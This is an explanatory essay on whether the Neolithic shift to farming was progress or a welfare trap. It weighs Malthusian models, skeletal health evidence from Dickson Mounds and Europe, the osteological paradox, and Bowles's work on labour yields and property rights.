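# The Neolithic Shift to Farming: Progress or Welfare Trap, and What It Implies for AI

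## The shift to farming and the ways of judging it

The Neolithic transition is the shift from foraging (living by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food) to growing crops and herding animals. It began about 11,700 years ago, after the last Ice Age, and happened independently in several parts of the world. Foragers mostly lived in small groups and moved with their food. Farmers settled in villages, stored food, and became far more numerous over the following millennia. Cities, writing and science arose in farming societies, as did landlords, taxes and epidemics. Archaeologists, economists and historians still disagree about whether the change was a gain, and much of the disagreement is about what to measure.

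### Where and when

Farming began independently in several parts of the world. *Let’s go fishing*, a quantitative study of how small-scale societies get their food, gives at least eleven centres and mentions several more candidates. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* lists centres including the Fertile Crescent (the arc of land from the Levant through southeastern Turkey to the Zagros mountains), China, Mesoamerica, the Andes, Near Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and eastern North America.

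The earliest domestic cereals date to between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago. In Mexico people were growing squash about 10,000 years ago, according to *Future-Proofing Agriculture* (2024), and maize, which descends from a wild grass called teosinte, about 9,000 years ago. Two millets in northern China had begun to adapt to life around people by about 6,500 years ago, and rice in central China by about 6,000, according to *Unravelling domestication* (2025). *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (2024) treats the Dadiwan culture, in the west of northern China, as a possible dead end, where people began to cultivate millet and then gave it up.

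All these dates are less exact than they look, because cultivation and domestication are different things. People cultivate a plant when they sow and tend it. Domestication is a genetic change that makes the plant dependent on people, such as cereal ears that keep their ripe grain instead of shattering. A community can tend a wild grass for a very long time without changing it. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, argue that domestication traits can also evolve without cultivation. They say that over the past decade or so their field has moved away from seeing domestication as a quick, deliberate invention in one core area and towards seeing it as slow, largely unconscious change along many parallel lines. If that is right, farming began without anyone deciding to invent it, as people made small choices about what to gather and where to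 sow, and the plants changed in response.

States came much later than farming. In *Transition to agriculture and first state presence*, Oana Borcan, Olsson and Putterman (2021) dated both events for the territories of 159 present-day countries. They date the start of farming to when a substantial population lived mainly on crops and herds, and they place the first full state in what is now Iraq, about 3400 BCE. Six "pristine" states arose with no existing state to copy, in Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus Valley, China, Mesoamerica and Peru. Their average lag from farming to a full state is 3,406 years. Where outsiders imposed the first state, the average lag is 2,731 years.

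The length of the gap depends on the starting point. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott puts 4,000 years between the key domestications and the first agrarian economies based on them. Inference's *Great Scott*, a review of the book, gives about the same figure for the time between domestic cereals and the first enduring states. Counting from the oldest domestic cereals to the Iraqi state of 3400 BCE gives a figure closer to 6,000. On any of these counts, farmers lived for thousands of years before a state taxed or conscripted them, so the harms of farming should be assessed separately from the harms of being governed.

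### Three yardsticks and five readings

We can judge whether farming was a gain in at least three ways: by whether the average person alive at the time was better off, by how many people got to live at all, or by how things turned out for distant descendants, including people alive now. The best-known accounts of the transition disagree partly because they use different measures, often implicitly.

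V. Gordon Childe, an Australian archaeologist, coined the phrase "Neolithic revolution" in *Man Makes Himself* (1936). He modelled it on the Industrial Revolution and placed it between the mastery of fire and a later "urban revolution". Villages that produced their own food grew and built up surpluses that later supported towns. This progress reading rests on the number of people and on what their descendants built. The discovery that early farmers ate badly need not refute it, since neither measure depends on the farmers' diet. Freethought Blogs' *Agriculture was a mistake…except to the 7 billion people* (2016) cites the population in its title.

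That title is aimed at Jared Diamond's *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race* (1987), a short magazine article that cites the skeletons of early farmers as evidence that they were sicker than foragers. Diamond judges farming by its effect on the average person at the time, and he writes that an elite gained while most people lost. He never defines "mistake", a fair criticism made in the blog post. He is undecided about distant descendants, and ends by asking whether the plight of hungry peasants will spread to everyone or whether the promised blessings of agriculture will at last arrive.

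In *Sapiens* (2014), the historian Yuval Noah Harari called the agricultural revolution "history's biggest fraud". He told Michigan Public in 2015 that farming obviously made humankind more powerful as a collective, but that the individual probably had a worse life afterwards. Peasants worked harder, and most of them got perhaps 90% of their calories from a single crop. Harari calls the process that locked people into farming the "luxury trap". As You On AI's *The Agricultural Revolution as History's Biggest Fraud* summarises it, the surplus let more children survive, the children needed more fields, the fields needed more work, and within a few generations giving up farming meant starvation.

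Scott also judges by the lives of ordinary people at the time, especially their freedom, but he mainly criticizes the early states, which he says grew up around grain because officials could tax it. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow see less value in all three yardsticks. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) they deny that farming set societies on a single path towards hierarchy. If different peoples took up farming, mixed it with foraging or dropped it, there may be no single transition to judge. Graeber and Wengrow ask how free people were to choose, which is closest to the yardstick of people's welfare at the time.

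Fashion has had some influence on which view of the shift to farming prevails. Spengler and colleagues write that the moral agenda of archaeologists has swung "like a pendulum". They trace the picture of farming as a destructive bargain to the *Man the Hunter* conference of 1966 and to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who called foragers "the original affluent society" and, they say, exaggerated his data. The picture spread in the 1980s and 1990s, when Diamond's article appeared. Spengler and colleagues also take a side, since they favour the unconscious model, and writers' motives do not change the skeletal evidence of poor health. But the influence of fashion is a reason to check what a writer measured before accepting their judgment of farming as good or bad.

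### The Malthusian mechanism

Early farming could raise output enormously without making farmers richer, because extra food leads to population growth, which returns income per head to a level set by birth and death rates. This is called the Malthusian mechanism, after Thomas Robert Malthus, who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798.

In a small model, income per head is y = A/√N, where N is the population and A is the level of technique, including the quality of the crops. The square root reflects scarce land, since four times as many people on the same fields produce only twice as much. The yearly birth rate is 0.02 + 0.01y and the death rate is 0.05 − 0.02y, so better-fed people have more children and die later. The population holds steady at y = 1, where both rates are 3%.

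Now suppose farming doubles A. Income rises to 2, births rise to 4%, deaths fall to 1%, and the population grows by 3% a year. Growth then slows, and it stops when N has quadrupled, because √N has doubled and income is back at 1. The typical person is as poor as before, although total output has quadrupled.

Farming changed more than A, though. Settled mothers did not have to carry infants from camp to camp and could have children closer together, so suppose that settled life adds 0.005 to the birth rate at every income. Births and deaths then balance at y = 0.83. Crowded villages also bred disease. If crowd disease adds 0.005 to the death rate instead, they balance at y = 1.17, because fewer people share the land. The survivors are richer and sicker. In a population of constant size, life expectancy at birth is one divided by the death rate, which allows a comparison of health as well:

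| Case | Income per head | Population | Total output | Life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (A = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33 years |
| Farming doubles A | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 33 years |
| A doubles, births up | 0.83 | 5.76 | 4.80 | 30 years |
| A doubles, deaths up | 1.17 | 2.94 | 3.43 | 32 years |
| A doubles, births and deaths up | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 29 years |

Output, population, income and health do not always change together. In the bottom row, output has quadrupled and people die almost five years younger on average, but income is the same as under foraging, so looking only at income would miss both changes.

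The coefficients here were chosen for easy arithmetic, but the economic historian Bradford DeLong (2026) reasons the same way with guesses at real magnitudes in *Theories of Economic History III*, a lecture at Oxford. He puts income per person at about $1,600 a year in modern terms for foragers and about $1,200 for early farmers. His explanation matches the table's third row. Farm life was easier on infants, so more of them survived, but land then ran short and the resulting poverty cancelled the gain in survival. In the model, the birth rate would have to rise by 0.0075 for income to fall by a quarter. DeLong also gives resources half the weight of ideas in producing income, which amounts to the same square root. He calls this "a reasonable middle point" and says he would adopt a better one if offered.

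The same arithmetic illustrates Harari's trap. Suppose the village that doubled A and then quadrupled in number goes back to foraging. A returns to 1 while N is still 4, so income drops to 0.5. Births fall to 2.5%, deaths rise to 4%, and the population eventually shrinks by three quarters. Each step towards farming benefited the people who took it, but once the population has quadrupled, the distant descendants of the first farmers are no better off than their foraging ancestors and cannot return to the old life without a catastrophe.

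The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), accepts the logic of the Malthusian model but doubts its premises. Ancient populations grew slowly, so a gain could last for centuries, and a plague, an invasion or a new technique often came before population reached its ceiling. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began. He grants that something like the Malthusian mechanism appears in places, most clearly after the Black Death, when there were fewer workers and wages often rose.

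The model adjusts much faster than that. Half of the income gain from doubling A is gone in about 27 years, and nine tenths in a little over a century, because the example lets births and deaths respond strongly to income. If A instead grows at a constant rate g, population must grow at 2g to keep income constant, which requires an income of 1 + 2g/0.03. DeLong estimates that technique advanced by less than 1% a century between 70,000 and 3000 BCE. At 0.007% a year, income would be half a percent above its resting level. Keeping it 10% above would require progress some twenty times faster. DeLong's average covers tens of thousands of years of foraging, so progress was probably faster in the farming millennia. That would raise income further above its resting level, as would a weaker response of births and deaths. It still seems unlikely that innovation alone kept early farmers far above the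 resting level for long.

Devereaux also objects that some comforts have little to do with births and deaths, and the arithmetic does not answer this. Two societies can eat the same 3,000 calories a day while one has tiled roofs, pottery and clean water from an aqueduct and the other has thatch and a well. A model with a single number for income treats them as equal.

### DeLong's objection to Diamond

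DeLong set out his main complaint against Diamond ten years before the Oxford lecture, in Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* (2016). He thinks Diamond is "broadly right" about the bones but missed the cause. Farming, DeLong argues, raised the calories people could get from an hour of work and let them invest in things that last. It was a bonanza for the generations that discovered it and those soon after. Population then grew until each mother had on average one daughter who herself had children. Farmers reached that balance at a much lower standard of living than foragers did. On this account, population growth made later farmers miserable, so a skeleton from a long-settled village is poor evidence about whether the first farmers chose badly.

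The charge is a little unfair. Diamond does write that the first farming bands enjoyed a "transient abundance" until population caught up with the food supply, and that farm women could bear a child every two years, while nomads spaced theirs four years apart. But he attributes farmers' poor health to starchy diets, the risk of crop failure and infection in crowded settlements, not to population growth using up the surplus food. A narrow diet would hurt the first generation of farmers as much as the fiftieth, whereas in DeLong's account health and income hold up for a while and then fall as the land fills. Skeletons from the first centuries of farming in one place could in principle distinguish the two explanations.

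DeLong also argues that whether the outcome was a disaster depends on whether it is better to have a few people who live very well or many who live poorly, and he thinks Diamond treats this open question in philosophy as closed. In the table, the foragers are one unit of people at income 1, and the farmers whose birth rate rose are 5.76 units at 0.83. If income stands in for welfare, farming lowered average welfare by 17% but raised the total nearly fivefold. A third method adds up how far each person's income is above or below the level at which a life is just worth living, which the archaeological record cannot establish. The farmers' total is larger if that level is below about 0.80, and the foragers' is larger if it is above.

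The strongest argument for seeing the shift as progress concerns distant descendants. DeLong argues that only the population density of farming could bring together enough minds to escape the Malthusian limit altogether. That escape took a very long time. In the outline of his graduate course, *WEEK 2*, DeLong (2026) describes life for the overwhelming majority between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE, about 260 generations, as "truly nasty, brutish, and short", with better technology producing more people but not better lives. Anyone who credits farming with modern medicine has to decide how much those generations count, and whether foragers would have reached it some other way in the same ten thousand years. The slow advance of technology before farming suggests that they would not have.

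## Health in the skeletons of Dickson Mounds and early Europe

Diamond's case against farming rests mostly on skeletons, but he starts with living foragers. One group of Kalahari Bushmen spends 12 to 19 hours a week getting food, and the Hadza of Tanzania spend 14 or fewer. In one study, the Bushmen's diet provided 2,140 calories and 93 grams of protein a day, though in a month when food was plentiful. Diamond admits that these foragers are poor evidence about people before farming because they have lived near farmers for thousands of years, so he turns to paleopathology, the study of disease and malnutrition in ancient remains. Mark Cohen and George Armelagos had gathered much of the evidence three years earlier in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), a volume with 19 regional case studies.

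Diamond's simplest evidence is height. He reports that in Greece and Turkey, men averaged 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) and women 5 feet 5 inches (165 cm) towards the end of the last Ice Age. By 3000 BCE, the averages had fallen to 5 feet 3 inches (160 cm) for men and 5 feet (152 cm) for women. The 15 cm drop among men is very large. But people in the region had been farming for thousands of years by 3000 BCE, so averages this far apart in time cannot show when the drop happened, or how much of it was due to crops, crowding, or newcomers with different ancestry.

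Diamond also used bones to argue that elites escaped the damage from farming. Royal skeletons from Greek tombs at Mycenae, from about 1500 BCE, were two or three inches taller than those of commoners and averaged one cavity or missing tooth instead of six. Among Chilean mummies from about 1000 CE, the elite had a quarter the rate of bone lesions from disease. Everyone in these comparisons lived in a farming society, so the differences are evidence about class, not about the shift from foraging to farming. Diamond relied on a cemetery in Illinois for evidence about that shift.

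### How illness marks teeth and bones

Enamel hypoplasias are lines or pits where the enamel of a tooth is too thin. Enamel forms over several years of childhood, from the tip of the crown towards the root. A serious illness or a spell of hunger interrupts this growth, and the thin band stays until the tooth wears down or falls out, because the body never repairs enamel. Goodman (1989), in *Dental Enamel Hypoplasias in Prehistoric Populations*, describes measuring the distance from each defect to the base of the crown, to a tenth of a millimetre, and using a standard chart of tooth growth to convert it into the child's age when the defect formed. He then matched defects across teeth, since an illness marks several teeth that are growing at the time, whereas a knock damages only one. The method cannot distinguish hunger from infection.

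Porotic hyperostosis is a patch of small holes in the outer surface of the skull. When a child is short of healthy red blood cells, the marrow inside the skull expands to make more, and the bone over it becomes thin and porous. Goodman and Diamond both interpret it as a sign of iron-deficiency anaemia, though other anaemias can also cause it.

Periosteal lesions are layers of new bone on the outside of a limb bone, often the shin. The membrane around the bone produces them when infection or injury inflames it. New bone is rough at first and becomes smooth as it heals, so a specialist can often tell whether the inflammation was still active when the person died.

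Archaeologists estimate adult height from the length of the limb bones, chiefly the thigh bone. They estimate age at death from signs such as the fusion of the growing ends of the bones and changes in the joint at the front of the pelvis. With enough skeletons, they can build a table of death rates by age and calculate life expectancy.

### Dickson Mounds

Dickson Mounds is a complex of dwellings and burials near Lewistown, Illinois. It holds an estimated 3,000 or more skeletons, and archaeologists have excavated nearly a third of them. They assign the dead to three overlapping periods by grave goods and body position. The earliest group were foragers, 74 to 125 people who moved between seasonal camps. The next group was influenced by maize-growing cultures further south, and the last lived in larger, more permanent villages and relied much more on maize.

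| | Foragers, about 950–1100 CE | Transitional, about 1050–1200 | Maize farmers, about 1200–1300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults and adolescents with enamel defects | 45% of 20 | 60% of 45 | 80% of 46 |
| Enamel defects per person | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| Children and adolescents with porotic hyperostosis | 16% | – | 64% |
| Children and adolescents with periosteal infection | 27% | – | 81% |
| Mean age at death, same people as the first row | 33.0 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

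Diamond reports that enamel defects rose by nearly 50%, anaemia fourfold and infectious lesions threefold. The last two figures match the table, but he does not mention that they concern people who died before adulthood. His enamel figure is lower than the 79% increase between the first and last columns. Pooling the foragers with the transitional group gives a baseline of 1.09 defects per person and a rise of 47%, which may be how he got his number. He also quotes Armelagos's estimate that life expectancy at birth was about 26 years before farming and 19 after.

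The defects cluster between ages two and four. Among the farmers, 57% of defects had formed by about age three, compared with 34% in the two earlier groups combined, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Goodman suspects an inadequate weaning diet and parasites. Earlier weaning among the farmers would fit Diamond's remark that farm women bore children more often.

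Besides taking up maize, the people at Dickson settled down, lived closer together and traded more with outsiders within about two centuries, so it is impossible to tell from the skeletons which effects came from diet and which from crowding. Diamond also cites an increase in worn spines, probably from hard labour. This is harder to generalise, since in many other places foragers have more arthritis than farmers, either because farmers worked less hard or because they died before their joints wore out.

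DeLong attributes farmers' poor health to gradual population growth, while Diamond attributes it to diet and infection. At Dickson the damage appeared within a century or two of the turn to maize, and that speed fits Diamond's explanation better. But population density rose over the same years, so land may also have been getting scarce.

### The osteological paradox

In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues published *The Osteological Paradox*, which challenged the practice of inferring that a population was sick because its skeletons look sick. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, count more than 2,500 citations of it and still treat the problem as open. Wood and colleagues point out that people differ in how easily they fall ill and die, in ways archaeologists cannot see. Those who die at a given age are on average frailer than people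 of the same age who survive, so a cemetery is a biased sample of the living. Populations also grow, shrink and take in migrants, which changes the mix of ages among the buried even if nobody's health changes.

Bone takes time to react to illness, so a person with a lesion survived long enough to form one. A skeleton without lesions may belong to someone who was healthy, was never exposed to the disease, or died of it within days.

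Two hypothetical villages, Hill and River, each have 100 children, and 50 in each fall gravely ill at the age of three. Hill's children are weak, and 40 of the 50 die before the illness can mark their teeth. River's are sturdier, and 40 of the 50 recover, each with a line in the tooth enamel. Hill ends up with 60 adults, 10 of whom (17%) have a line. River ends up with 90 adults, 40 of whom (44%) have one. An archaeologist who compared the adults' teeth would call River the sicker village, although 40 children died in Hill and only 10 in River.

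Age at death can mislead in a different way. Suppose the villages are equally healthy. In both, 40% of people die at two and the other 60% at 42, so life expectancy at birth is 26. Hill's population is constant, and the average age in its cemetery is also 26. In River, births double every 40 years. The people who die there at 42 were born 40 years before the two-year-olds who die in the same year, when there were half as many births. River's cemetery therefore holds 30 adults, rather than 60, for every 40 small children, and the average age in it is 19.

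Those are the two figures Armelagos gave for Dickson Mounds. The ages in the example are invented, but any growing population buries more children relative to adults than a constant one with the same death rates. Unless researchers know the growth rate, they cannot tell whether a cemetery has many children because children died at a high rate or because mothers had many children.

### Whether the paradox explains Dickson Mounds

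The life expectancy figure is the weakest part of Diamond's evidence. A village that doubles every 40 years grows by about 1.75% a year, or nearly sixfold in a century. That is fast, but archaeologists describe the later population at Dickson as larger and denser, and migrants may have added to it. At half a percent a year, the average age at death in River's cemetery would be 24, so slower growth would explain two years of the seven-year drop.

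The ages at death in the bottom row of the table are another reason for caution. Among the 111 adolescents and adults whose teeth Goodman reports on, the farmers died on average less than two years younger than the foragers. That gap is small, since ages at death within each group typically differ by more than a decade. Most of a fall in life expectancy at birth from 26 to 19 would then have to come from deaths in childhood, and a rising birth rate inflates the number of children in a cemetery more than the number of adults. However, an earlier study of the cemetery, which Goodman cites, found that life expectancy was lower among the farmers at every age.

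The enamel defects are harder to explain away. In the example, equal numbers of children fall ill in the two villages, and the ratio of marked to unmarked adults is four times higher in River because a sick child there is four times as likely to survive. At Dickson, that ratio was 9 to 11 among the foragers and 4 to 1 among the maize farmers, almost a fivefold rise. For the paradox alone to account for this, sick children in the maize villages must have been about five times as likely to survive as sick forager children. Even if every sick farm child had recovered, four in five sick forager children would have died. With only 20 foragers in the sample, the true ratio is uncertain, and better survival may have contributed, but a much simpler explanation is that more children fell ill.

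Goodman also found that, over the whole sample, people with more enamel defects died younger, whereas they should have died later if the defects were a mark of sturdiness. People with no defect formed between the ages of three and a half and seven died at 35.8 on average, those with one at 31.4, and those with two or three at 25.6. The gap was widest among the maize farmers, from 37.5 years for those with no defect to 21.8 for those with two or three, although only seven people were in the last group. Among the foragers, the nine people with a defect died about three years later than the eleven without, which could easily be chance. Population growth alone cannot produce the overall pattern, because it lowers the average age at death of people with and without defects alike. McFadden and colleagues cite similar findings for the Ancestral Puebloans of the American Southwest, where people with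 enamel defects had a higher risk of death.

Goodman attributes the gap in lifespan to social status. A person who was poor as a child would be hungry and exposed to infection both then and as an adult, and differences in status were probably greatest in the maize period, when the gap was largest. He does not rule out that childhood illness did lasting bodily harm. Under either explanation, the early deaths are evidence that the lines reflect real damage.

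The bone lesions are more ambiguous. In a study of medieval London that McFadden and colleagues discuss, people with active periosteal lesions had lower survival than their peers, while people with healed lesions had higher survival, as the paradox would suggest. Dickson's increase from 27% to 81% could therefore mean that infection became more common, or that more children survived long enough for infection to reach the bone. All of these children died young, so it is odd to read their lesions as a sign of good health, but some may have died more slowly than earlier children did. Counting active and healed lesions separately would help decide between these explanations.

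Researchers have not agreed on a general solution to the paradox. McFadden and colleagues complain that many papers mention it in passing and then interpret lesions as before, or raise it only when a result is surprising. Comparing two periods does not remove the problem, because hidden frailty and growth rates may differ between them. McFadden and colleagues propose simulating populations person by person, with known rates of illness and death, to see which histories could produce a given cemetery.

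### Height in Europe

Height can be estimated from nearly every adult skeleton with a complete thigh bone, so samples are larger than for lesions, and the estimate does not depend on a specialist's judgment of what counts as a defect. The paradox still applies, because better survival of stunted children would lower the average height of adults. Height also depends on ancestry.

Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured the limb bones of 407 adults who lived in central and southeast Europe between about 7100 BCE and 850 CE. The sample included 52 foragers from two cemeteries on the Danube in Serbia and 141 early farmers from six cemeteries between southwest Germany and Serbia. The early farmers were shorter and lighter than both the foragers and later farmers, and their shins were short relative to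 their thighs, another sign of poor growth. The loss was greater among women. Other evidence from the same cemeteries shows high childhood stress, many infections and hard physical work.

Most of these farmers lived within a few centuries of the region's first farming villages, which again suggests that the harm came early. However, they were not first-generation farmers. Farming had spread from the Near East over millennia, and their ancestors may already have been short when they arrived.

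The Danube foragers are also an unusual comparison group, because they lived in large, semi-permanent settlements in a gorge rich in fish. Macintosh and colleagues say that these foragers do not necessarily represent others in Europe. Comparing farmers with people who lived in one of the best fishing spots in Europe is likely to exaggerate the harm farming did to health.

The farmers who spread into Europe came largely from the Near East and were not descendants of the local foragers, so part of the difference in height could be inherited. Ancient DNA can help account for this. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) estimated each person's height from the limb bones and again from genetic variants known to affect height, then compared the two estimates across periods. Early farmers fell short of their genetic prediction by a few centimetres relative to the foragers before them, and the shortfall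 narrowed in later periods. It was smaller and less certain when the researchers allowed for broader differences in ancestry, because genetic predictions built on modern Europeans work less well for ancient people. A few centimetres is a more credible estimate of the typical loss in Europe than Diamond's 15.

*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) tracks height in Italy and the surrounding islands over 30,000 years. It plots 361 estimates of stature on a continuous timeline instead of grouping people into foragers and farmers. Average height fell slowly during the Ice Age, then faster from about 9,000 years ago, some 900 years before farming reached the region. It was lowest about 6,500 years ago. Comparing only the averages before and after farming would make farming look like the cause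 of a decline that began long before it.

Parkinson and colleagues also estimated population from 5,263 radiocarbon dates, on the reasoning that more people leave more dateable sites. Population rose sharply when farming arrived, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for a thousand years. Heights kept falling during the decline and reached their lowest at about the same time as population, although a simple Malthusian account predicts that they would recover as population fell. Perhaps some hardship reduced both, but there are too few skeletons to date the lowest heights exactly.

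Diet seems to have changed less than Diamond's account suggests. Heavy nitrogen becomes more concentrated at each step of the food chain, so its level in bone gives a rough measure of how much meat, milk and fish people ate. In this region the average was 10.0 parts per thousand among the last foragers, 9.3 among the first farmers and 10.7 in the Copper Age, and individuals in each group typically differed from the average by 1.5 or more. The first farmers probably ate somewhat less animal food than the last foragers, but they did not live only on grain.

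Parkinson and colleagues favour the explanation that settled people in crowded villages used more of their energy to fight infection and bear children, which left less for growth. This would explain how a population could be shorter and more numerous at once. It also means that short stature is a sign of physical strain but not a complete measure of health.

### Where farming did not make people shorter

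A review of studies from several continents, quoted in Discover's *Grain, disease, and innovation*, found that height fell in most cases as people came to rely more on farming. The blog's author accepts this as a broad tendency but thinks the review's abstract makes the result look tidier than it is. Stock and colleagues (2023), however, compared body size in the Levant, Europe, the Nile Valley, South Asia and China, and found that height stayed roughly stable in the Levant and China, two of the places where people first domesticated crops. People in both places mixed foraging and farming for a very long time. In some other regions, height began to fall before farming started.

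The exceptions fit the idea that abrupt change did the most damage. At Dickson, a community went from seasonal camps to maize villages within a few generations, and in central Europe farming arrived already developed, whereas people in the Levant and China had millennia to adjust their diets and habits. The crop mattered too, since maize is low in some essential nutrients. Intensive maize farming in the Americas often went with more infant deaths, tooth decay and anaemia, but there is little sign of these problems among early rice farmers in Asia.

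Even so, the studies are not independent. Jay Stock is an author of the work on central Europe, the work on Italy and the comparison of five regions, and the studies use some of the same kinds of estimates. Far more skeletons also come from Europe than from anywhere else, so finding no decline in a region with few skeletons is weaker evidence that none occurred.

Where health did decline, recovery was slow. In central Europe it took thousands of years, and women, who had lost the most, recovered the most. In Italy height began to recover about 1,600 years after farming arrived, and women lagged behind men until roughly 2,000 years ago. Macintosh and colleagues point to ploughs, better crops and more dairying to explain the recovery. Wells, Pomeroy and Stock (2021), in *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, propose that milk drove much of it once adults could digest milk, a trait that natural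 selection spread quickly in northern and central Europe. This is a hypothesis, and the timing fits only loosely because some European populations had drunk milk for millennia before the trait became common. If they are right, health recovered partly because people whose bodies were less suited to the farmers' diet died, especially mothers in childbirth.

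## The first farmers of Southwest Asia

DeLong's picture of farming as a bonanza for its first generations depends on an hour of farm work yielding more food than an hour of foraging. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) estimated that an hour of growing cereals by hand yielded about 1,041 calories, compared with 1,662 for foraging. Farming did produce far more food per hectare, but there were perhaps five million people on earth at the end of the Ice Age, so most groups were short of labour, not land. If Bowles is right, people in the Fertile Crescent took up work that yielded about three-fifths as much food per hour as foraging.

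### Calories per hour

No one recorded working hours 11,000 years ago, so Bowles used records of recent farmers and foragers. They covered 15 crops grown with hand tools, mostly where land was plentiful, and five groups of foragers. He excluded anyone who used guns, vehicles or draft animals.

Bowles's count includes the work of storing and processing a crop as well as growing it. Maize growers in Mexico in 1944 harvested 1.58 kg for each hour in the field. Bowles subtracts a tenth for storage losses and a twentieth for seed, which leaves 1.35 kg, and grinding that much with stone tools takes 2.35 hours. About a fifth of the weight is inedible or wasted. At roughly 3,600 calories a kilogram, the rest provides about 3,800 calories for 3.35 hours of work, or about 1,150 an hour. Counting only the time in the field would give 3,800 an hour, more than double the foragers' average, so the poor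 return on cereals comes mostly from grinding them.

Early farmers probably had more land than the recent ones, so Bowles raised every crop figure by 8%, his estimate of the effect of doubling a family's land. That estimate comes from 19 millet-growing families in the Gambia, and the effect of land in that sample was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Bowles then allowed for risk, since a farmer who relies on two crops suffers more from a bad year than a forager with nine main foods. He estimated how far harvests fall in bad years from Colorado maize yields reconstructed from tree rings. He estimated the harm from a shortfall by comparing how many children survived among 206 Kenyan farming women with different amounts of land. The risk was equivalent to losing 8% of the food for farmers and 2% for foragers, or 14% and 4% when he used medieval English wheat records instead. He also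 lowered his estimate for farming because the food arrives months after the work. Together, these adjustments only reduce farming's yield from 63% of foraging's to 58 or 59%.

The direction of the gap is more credible than its size. The sample has only five foraging groups, and they differ widely. In one statistical test, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 time in 200, but in another it would do so about 1 time in 13. Most of the known biases, however, favor farming. Recent farmers have metal blades and crops improved over millennia, whereas recent foragers live mainly on land that farmers did not want. The main bias in the other direction is land scarcity, which he tried to correct for.

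Even an accurate average would not tell us whether the first step toward farming was foolish, because a forager who thinks of sowing a patch of barley compares it with the least rewarding hour of the week, perhaps spent collecting tiny seeds. Bowles accepts that a little farming could be worthwhile on these terms, although he said of farming in WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), "When you add it all up, it was not a bargain." The comparison reverses as farming expands, because people still collect only the best wild foods and the next field is further away. This reasoning can therefore explain small-scale planting, but it has trouble explaining why some people came to live almost entirely on crops.

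### Ownership as the missing advantage

Bowles and the economist Jung-Kyoo Choi think the advantage of farming came from ownership. Mobile foragers generally share large amounts of food, which discourages anyone from planting. About half a century ago, two men among the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, tried growing rice. The rest of the group harvested the crop and shared it with everyone, as their customs required, so the two men gave up.

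Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, model this problem algebraically. A farmer among people who share food supplies all the seed but gives away half the harvest, so farming is worthwhile only if its net yield exceeds that of foraging by more than the amount of seed. They suggest that early farmers had to set aside seed equal to about a third of their net harvest. A lone farmer would then need to get 50% more food than a forager, and Bowles estimates that farmers got much less.

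On their account, farming began among foragers who had already settled down. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, people lived near a gazelle migration route and could stay in one place, with houses and stores that belonged to particular households. A steadier climate after the Ice Age allowed more such settlements. Once people respected one another's possession of a house or a store, they could extend the rule to a field. The rule suits crops better than wild food because it is much easier to see who holds a small plot. A hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two-thirds of a family's calories, whereas foragers used about 60 square kilometres for every five people. Farming could therefore reduce quarrels enough to compensate for a lower yield.

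Bowles and Choi (2013) first set out their full argument using a simulation, in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*. The simulated people foraged or farmed, then shared their food or tried to take someone else's. Some always shared, some shared and punished those who refused, and some respected ownership of farmed food. People occasionally changed strategy or moved to another group, and farm yields varied with climate records from ice cores. In the simulation, farming and property rights emerged together, at about the date archaeologists observe. The Santa Fe Institute (2013), where Bowles works, described the two as evolving "shoulder-to-shoulder".

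The match in dates is weaker evidence than it sounds. The climate record is an input, so a model in which farming becomes feasible when the climate calms will tend to produce farming at about the right time, whatever it assumes about property. The greater ease of owning crops is also an assumption.

In *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights* (2015), Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas ran the simulation with 12 million random combinations of 11 settings. They kept the combinations in which most people were farming by 9,000 years ago, as they explain in The Conversation's *Why we think the very first farmers were small groups*. Property rights made farming more likely, and farming could spread even when it yielded less than foraging. But it was most likely to spread in groups of around four to six people, far smaller than the early villages of Southwest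 Asia.

The 2019 model shows why small groups matter. People meet in pairs, each holding food worth *v*, and losing a fight costs *c*. Sharers split food with everyone except known refusers, whom they fight. Owners defend their own food and leave other people's alone, except that with probability *m* they dispute who possesses it. With *v* = 1, *c* = 2 and *m* = 0.2, the average payoffs are:

| | Partner is a sharer | Partner is an owner |
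|---|---|---|
| Sharer's payoff | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Owner's payoff | −0.6 | 0.6 |

A lone owner among sharers does very badly, so sharing persists. Owners do better than sharers only once the proportion of owners exceeds [*v*(1 − *m*) + *c*(1 + *m*)] / 2*c*, which is 80% here. If disputes are more common, with *m* = 0.8, the threshold is 95%. Settled life and crops lower *m* and so lower the threshold, but it stays above one half for any values in the formula, so owning can take over only if most of the group switches to it at about the same time.

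In Bowles and Choi's model, this happens by chance. Suppose a group has six households, and each departs from custom in one period out of ten. The five owners needed at a threshold of 80% appear together about once in 18,000 periods. A threshold of 95% requires all six households to switch, which happens once in a million periods. With twelve households and a threshold of 80%, enough owners appear together about once in 180 million periods. Bowles and Choi consider these long odds a strength of the model, since farming began independently only about a dozen times.

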